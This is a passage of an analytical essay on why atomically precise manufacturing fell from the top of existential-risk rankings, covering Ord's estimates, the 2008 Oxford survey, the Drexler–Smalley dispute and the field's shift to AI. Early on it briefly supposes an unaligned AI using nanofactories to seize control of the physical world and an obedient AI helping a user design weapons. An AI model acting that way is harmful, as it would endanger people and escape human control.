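The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, may arrive before advanced nanotechnology. A superintelligence that served humanity well could help design defences and controls for nanofactories, but if it did not, humanity might lose control of its future before any terrorist used a nanofactory to make a weapon. In both cases APM would add less risk of its own. Snodin likewise thought that plans for nanotechnology would probably be much less useful if transformative AI came first, because so much else would change, though he was not confident of this.

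APM would still be dangerous if transformative AI came first. Snodin expected that such AI might lead to APM being developed rapidly, which would leave little time to prepare. An AI system that faithfully obeyed its users could also help one of them design weapons for a nanofactory to build.

It is unclear which of Ord's estimates would include such a case. Aird could not tell whether the 1 in 10 for unaligned AI includes deliberate misuse of obedient systems. If an unaligned AI used nanofactories to gain control of the physical world, Ord would presumably count the catastrophe under AI. The 1 in 10, his highest estimate, may therefore already include some of the danger from APM, and the 1 in 50 would cover only the rest.

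APM could also arrive before transformative AI. Snodin thought it might bring transformative AI sooner by making computers cheaper and more powerful, probably before it had any effect on weapons. In that case, APM might add to existential risk mainly by hastening the danger from AI, which Ord considers the largest.

### Ord's later talk and his critics

In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord described how "four of the biggest risks" (climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and AI) had changed since he wrote the book. He did not discuss nanotechnology. This omission is consistent with a low ranking, but it doesn't show that he had lowered his estimate, because he was not trying to cover every risk. Aird observed that the book's policy and research recommendations include nothing specific to any of the five risks in the pool, although Ord does make recommendations about nuclear war, which he considers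 a twentieth as dangerous as the pool.

Ord's critics have also focused on AI and pandemics. Aird's database includes counter-estimates from James Fodor, who in 2020 put existential risk from unaligned AI at 0.05 per cent and extinction risk from engineered pandemics at 0.0002 per cent. Fodor said nobody should take these figures very seriously, because there was too little information for sensible estimates. Other researchers challenged his inputs, and one of them, Rohin Shah, offered much higher figures for AI. *Exaggerating the risks part 13 Ord on biorisk* is part of a series that questions high estimates of existential risk from biology.

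Fodor gave no matching estimate for nanotechnology, so his critique cannot settle how its risk compares with that of AI. Substituting his AI figure into Ord's table and leaving the rest unchanged would make the pool that includes APM forty times as dangerous as AI. But anyone sceptical enough to cut the AI risk from 10 per cent to 0.05 per cent would probably make a large cut to APM as well.

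## How nanotechnology lost its place among the leading existential risks

Ord's low ranking of nanotechnology would have surprised many people who wrote about human extinction in the 2000s. They often ranked it as high as AI, and sometimes higher.

### From Joy's warning to the Oxford survey

In April 2000 Wired magazine published *Why the future doesn't need us*, a long warning by Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000) argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics threatened human survival because all three could produce things that copy themselves. None would need rare materials or large facilities. He called the danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction", since knowledge alone would let a few individuals cause destruction that had once required a state. Twenty years later, Ord expressed much the same worry about democratisation.

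Joy had changed his mind about the timing. He spoke about ethics at the Foresight Institute's first nanotechnology conference in 1989, but physicists then convinced him that the technology might never work, or at least not soon. In the summer of 1999 another physicist told him that molecular electronics, which uses single molecules as circuit elements, had become practical. Joy expected profits from molecular electronics to draw investment into the rest of the field, and concluded that the breakthrough to assemblers was "quite likely within the next 20 years". This was a weak inference, because a molecule that switches a current does not build anything. Nobody had built an assembler by 2020, when his twenty years ended and *The Precipice* appeared.

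Two years after Joy's essay, Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, listed ways in which intelligent life on Earth could suddenly go extinct. He put them roughly in order of probability:

1. deliberate misuse of nanotechnology
2. nuclear war
3. the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we are living
4. a badly programmed superintelligence
5. a genetically engineered disease
6. accidental misuse of nanotechnology, or grey goo

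Natural disease and asteroids came further down Bostrom's list, which he offered tentatively as a basis for discussion. He put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first because he thought a destructive replicator the size of a bacterium would be considerably easier to develop than a defence against it. He expected a period of vulnerability in which the only protection would be to keep the technology out of the wrong hands. He thought this would be difficult because the technology would not require rare isotopes or large factories that inspectors could look for. Even if defences came in time, he feared an arms race between states.

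Ord's estimates almost reverse this order. AI and engineered pandemics, which Bostrom ranked fourth and fifth, are the two largest specific risks in Ord's table, and nuclear war is far below both.

The best-known numbers from the period come from an informal questionnaire at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford in July 2008. Participants gave their best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the median answers, some of which appear below.

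| Cause of death before 2100 | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Largest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Largest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |

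The median estimate for extinction from all causes was 19 per cent. Nanotechnology weapons and AI tied as the most likely causes, but respondents thought the weapons more likely than AI to kill a million people. Dividing the median for extinction by the median for a million deaths is crude, but it suggests that even in 2008 respondents thought an AI disaster of that size more likely to end in extinction, with a chance of about 1 in 2, compared with about 1 in 5 for nanotechnology weapons.

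Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, although some may have meant zero, and counting those as zero could have lowered the medians. They also warned of cognitive biases, including the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge an event likely because examples come easily to mind. That bias may have affected the answers, since Phoenix and Treder gave a talk on molecular manufacturing at the same conference. The survey report plots each answer as a dot, and the dots are widely scattered, but it includes neither figures for the spread nor the number of respondents.

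Much of this evidence also comes from a small group of people. Bostrom wrote the 2002 list, helped to report the survey and co-edited the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which included the chapter *Nanotechnology as global catastrophic risk*. The few people who studied human extinction ranked nanotechnology high among the risks.

### Why the numbers cannot measure the fall

The survey's 5 per cent for nanotechnology weapons can't be compared directly with Ord's 2 per cent, twelve years later, for the pool that includes nanotechnology, because the first is a group's median and the second is one author's judgement. The difference therefore doesn't show that the estimated risk fell by more than half. Ord may have been less worried than the median respondent all along. He co-authored another talk at the conference, so he may have filled in the questionnaire, but the report does not identify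 anyone's answers.

The survey figure also covers only extinction, while Ord's covers existential catastrophe, a broader category. His period is slightly longer, a century instead of the 92 years to 2100, and his figure includes four other kinds of risk. Each of these differences should make Ord's number larger, yet it is smaller, so it is fair to say that Ord in 2020 thought nanotechnology less dangerous than the typical respondent did in 2008. But nobody asked the same people the same question twice, so the size of any change in opinion is unknown.

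Low estimates also existed before Ord's. In 2015, Pamlin and Armstrong put the risk from nanotechnology at only 0.01 per cent. Armstrong was working at the time at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that published the survey. Their estimate was 500 times lower than the survey's 5 per cent, a much larger gap than the one between the survey and Ord.

### The record after 2010

The decline in discussion of nanotechnology as an existential risk is easier to see than any decline in estimates of that risk. Aird wrote in 2020 that nanotechnology had been among the most prominently discussed existential risks until around 2010, that it had received less attention since, and that few people had publicly explained the change. This was his impression rather than a count of publications, but the later record fits it.

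80,000 Hours published its profile of atomically precise manufacturing in 2022, with the rating "Potentially top depending on fit". By December 2025 the rating was "Sometimes recommended". This may be only a new name for the same category, because the explanation beneath it hardly changed. Both versions say that work on the problem could be among the best ways of improving the long-term future, but that it offers fewer opportunities than the organisation's top priorities. 80,000 Hours recommends that at least two or three people work on it full time. It also considers an existential threat from nuclear weapons or transformative AI more likely than one from nanotechnology. Ord's table, by contrast, ranks the pool of risks that includes nanotechnology above nuclear war.

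The Foresight Institute has broadened its work beyond nanotechnology. In about 2019, its *Accelerating Toward Futures of Existential Hope* still described a "focus on atomic precision" and reported a workshop on using AI to speed up nanotechnology. By 2025, according to its *Request for Proposals, AI Safety Grant*, the institute was offering $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year in AI safety grants for AI security, neurotechnology, safe interaction among many AI systems, and the automation of research and forecasting.

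In 2026 the Foresight Institute lists nanotechnology as one of its six focus areas, alongside secure AI, neurotechnology, longevity, space and "existential hope". Its *AI-first science* grant programme, which has an application deadline of 31 October, covers biology, neuroscience and nanotechnology and typically pays $30,000 to $100,000 per project. Foresight still funds nanotechnology, its original subject, but now partly as something for AI to accelerate.

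### Slow progress and the quarrel with chemists

The simplest explanation for the loss of interest is that the technology didn't arrive. Outsiders also had little reason to follow its development. Snodin had the impression that most researchers in the relevant fields had never heard of APM, and he thought the first steps towards it would have few commercial uses.

Slow progress cannot be the whole explanation. In 2008, 22 years after *Engines of Creation*, nobody had a working assembler, yet the survey's respondents still put nanotechnology weapons at the top. Soon afterwards, AI began to advance faster than APM, which made nanotechnology seem less pressing by comparison.

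Another explanation is a quarrel with established chemists. The most famous dispute was between Drexler and Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In 2001 Smalley argued that an assembler would need many tiny "fingers" to control all the atoms around a reaction. He said the fingers would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go of the atoms they held.

Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes assemble molecules without them. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, so a machine that depended on them would be limited to materials that water chemistry can produce, which excludes many. Drexler said his factory would need neither enzymes nor water, because its machinery would bring reactive molecules together in the right position. Smalley did not believe that pushing two molecules together would reliably produce the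 intended reaction. He ended by accusing Drexler of frightening children with stories of self-replicating robots.

*Chemical & Engineering News* published the exchange between Drexler and Smalley in December 2003, and Drexler reprinted it in the later edition of *Engines of Creation*. Smalley's first objection did not apply to Drexler's proposal, but his last one identified the real gap in the argument, the step from wet biological machines to dry ones. Neither man had an experiment that could settle the dispute.

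Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, treats hostility of this kind as one possible reason why molecular nanotechnology stayed so small. Muehlhauser was studying the history of philanthropy for Open Philanthropy, and he found the same pattern in cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of later revival:

- Advocates courted a wide popular audience before they had done much technical work.
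- They wrote dismissively about the scientists in neighbouring fields.
- Those scientists resented the publicity, wrongly suspected that it had brought in a lot of money, and worked to keep the newcomers out.

The order of events in nanotechnology fits, since Drexler published *Engines* six years before *Nanosystems*. But Muehlhauser's detailed examples of exclusion, such as rules barring people from a professional society, all come from cryonics. He was "very uncertain" whether any of this made much difference, and said that doubts about feasibility might explain everything. The two sides were also not always fighting. At one conference, MIT Technology Review found enthusiasts and working researchers "largely oblivious to the other's ideas".

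The quarrel is unlikely to have been a direct cause, because it peaked in 2003 and nanotechnology weapons still topped the Oxford survey in 2008. If it lowered the perceived risk, it probably did so by discouraging research that might have kept people worried.

### Where the money went

Public funding is the most plausible link. The US government began the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000. In December 2003, the month of the published exchange with Smalley, President George W. Bush signed a law giving the initiative a firmer basis. Muehlhauser, who dates the initiative to 2003, says its creation largely excluded Drexler and sidelined his ideas in favour of more feasible work in chemistry and materials science.

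The money almost certainly went elsewhere, since the initiative never had a focused programme to develop APM. It is less clear what the money would have achieved. If the science is as difficult as Jones believes, a share of the budget might have enlarged the field without producing a nanofactory. The funding did change what "nanotechnology" meant to most people, and warnings that it could end the world are harder to take seriously when people associate it with coatings and sunscreen.

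### Grey goo

Experts' loss of belief in grey goo does not explain why people stopped worrying about nanotechnology, because grey goo is an accident and the greater concern was deliberate attacks. Bostrom had already ranked accidents well below deliberate misuse in 2002, and the survey's respondents thought an accident was one-tenth as likely as weapons to cause extinction. Accidents were therefore already considered a lesser risk when nanotechnology as a whole still ranked near the top.

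In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Nick Bostrom, May 4, 2015* (2015), Bostrom still named deliberate grey goo and an arms race as the most troubling risks from nanotechnology. He also thought faster progress towards the technology would probably increase existential risk.

The decline of the grey goo scenario may have mattered more to the general public. It was the one nanotechnology disaster that anyone could picture, and cheap weapons made in desktop factories never attracted as much interest.

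### The move to AI

The same conversation shows that Bostrom's attention had shifted to AI. It began with AI safety, covered it at length, and came to nanotechnology last. One of the three dangers he listed for nanotechnology was that it would provide better computer hardware and so bring powerful AI sooner. He still took the older risks seriously, but he was mostly working on AI and had published a book on superintelligence the year before.

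Drexler also shifted his work towards AI. He joined the Future of Humanity Institute, where in 2019 he published *Reframing Superintelligence*, a long report arguing that advanced AI could take the form of many specialised services instead of a single agent with goals of its own. His newsletter, AI Prospects, is also mainly about AI, although he argues there that AI has revived the prospects for nanotechnology.

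This move fits the dates better than the other explanations do. It also helps to explain why so few people argued publicly that nanotechnology had become safer, since researchers can leave a subject without lowering their estimate of its danger. The most likely reason for the move is the contrast in technical progress. A young researcher choosing a subject in 2015 could study AI systems that improved every year, while nanotechnology's proposed factories still existed only in calculations.

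Ord knew Drexler's work at first hand. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) examined why we see no sign of other civilisations in a universe with so many stars. They showed that the puzzle comes largely from multiplying single best guesses for very uncertain quantities, such as the chance that life begins on a suitable planet. Once the calculation includes the full uncertainty, there is a substantial chance that we are alone. The paper isn't about manufacturing, and it doesn't show that the three discussed APM. But they all worked at the same institute, and the paper came out two years before *The Precipice*. It is therefore much more likely that Ord kept his treatment of APM brief because he judged that other risks deserved the space than because he was unfamiliar with the subject.

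### What people have learned from it about AI

Anyone who doubts the more alarming forecasts about AI can point to nanotechnology. Joy thought assemblers and intelligent robots might both exist by 2030, and leading thinkers on extinction ranked nanotechnology weapons beside superintelligence, but the feared form of nanotechnology then stalled. The episode does show that serious people can be badly wrong about timing, and that a vivid argument that a technology is physically possible is not evidence of when it will be built.

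The comparison with AI fails because APM had no working prototype and no early products to fund the next stage, whereas companies sell AI systems at every stage and invest the revenue in better ones. The stall in APM is also a poor precedent for deliberate restraint. Joy asked the world to give up dangerous research, but no government stopped work on APM because of his warning, and most simply funded other work.

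Andrew Maynard and Sean Dudley took a more hopeful view in the journal Nature Nanotechnology in 2023, treating nanotechnology as a case of fairly successful governance. They argued that AI developers should learn from how the public and experts from other fields were brought in early. The 2003 American law, for example, called for public discussion and for research on ethical and environmental effects.

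That success, however, concerned nanomaterials, not APM. Regulators can test a new nanoparticle for toxicity, which is the main worry about it, and restrict its use. With a nanofactory, the main worry is what its owner might choose to build. Nobody has had to govern nanotechnology of that kind, so the experience is more useful for ordinary product safety in AI than for the dangers that concern Ord.

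Muehlhauser, who had a narrower purpose, chose his cases partly because they resembled the small field of AI safety in 2016. His account suggests that such a field should do technical work before seeking publicity and avoid insulting people in neighbouring fields. This advice seems sensible, but the two fields had different aims. Drexler's followers needed chemists to believe that a new technology was possible and to help create it, while AI safety researchers were asking an established field to take more care with a technology it was already building.
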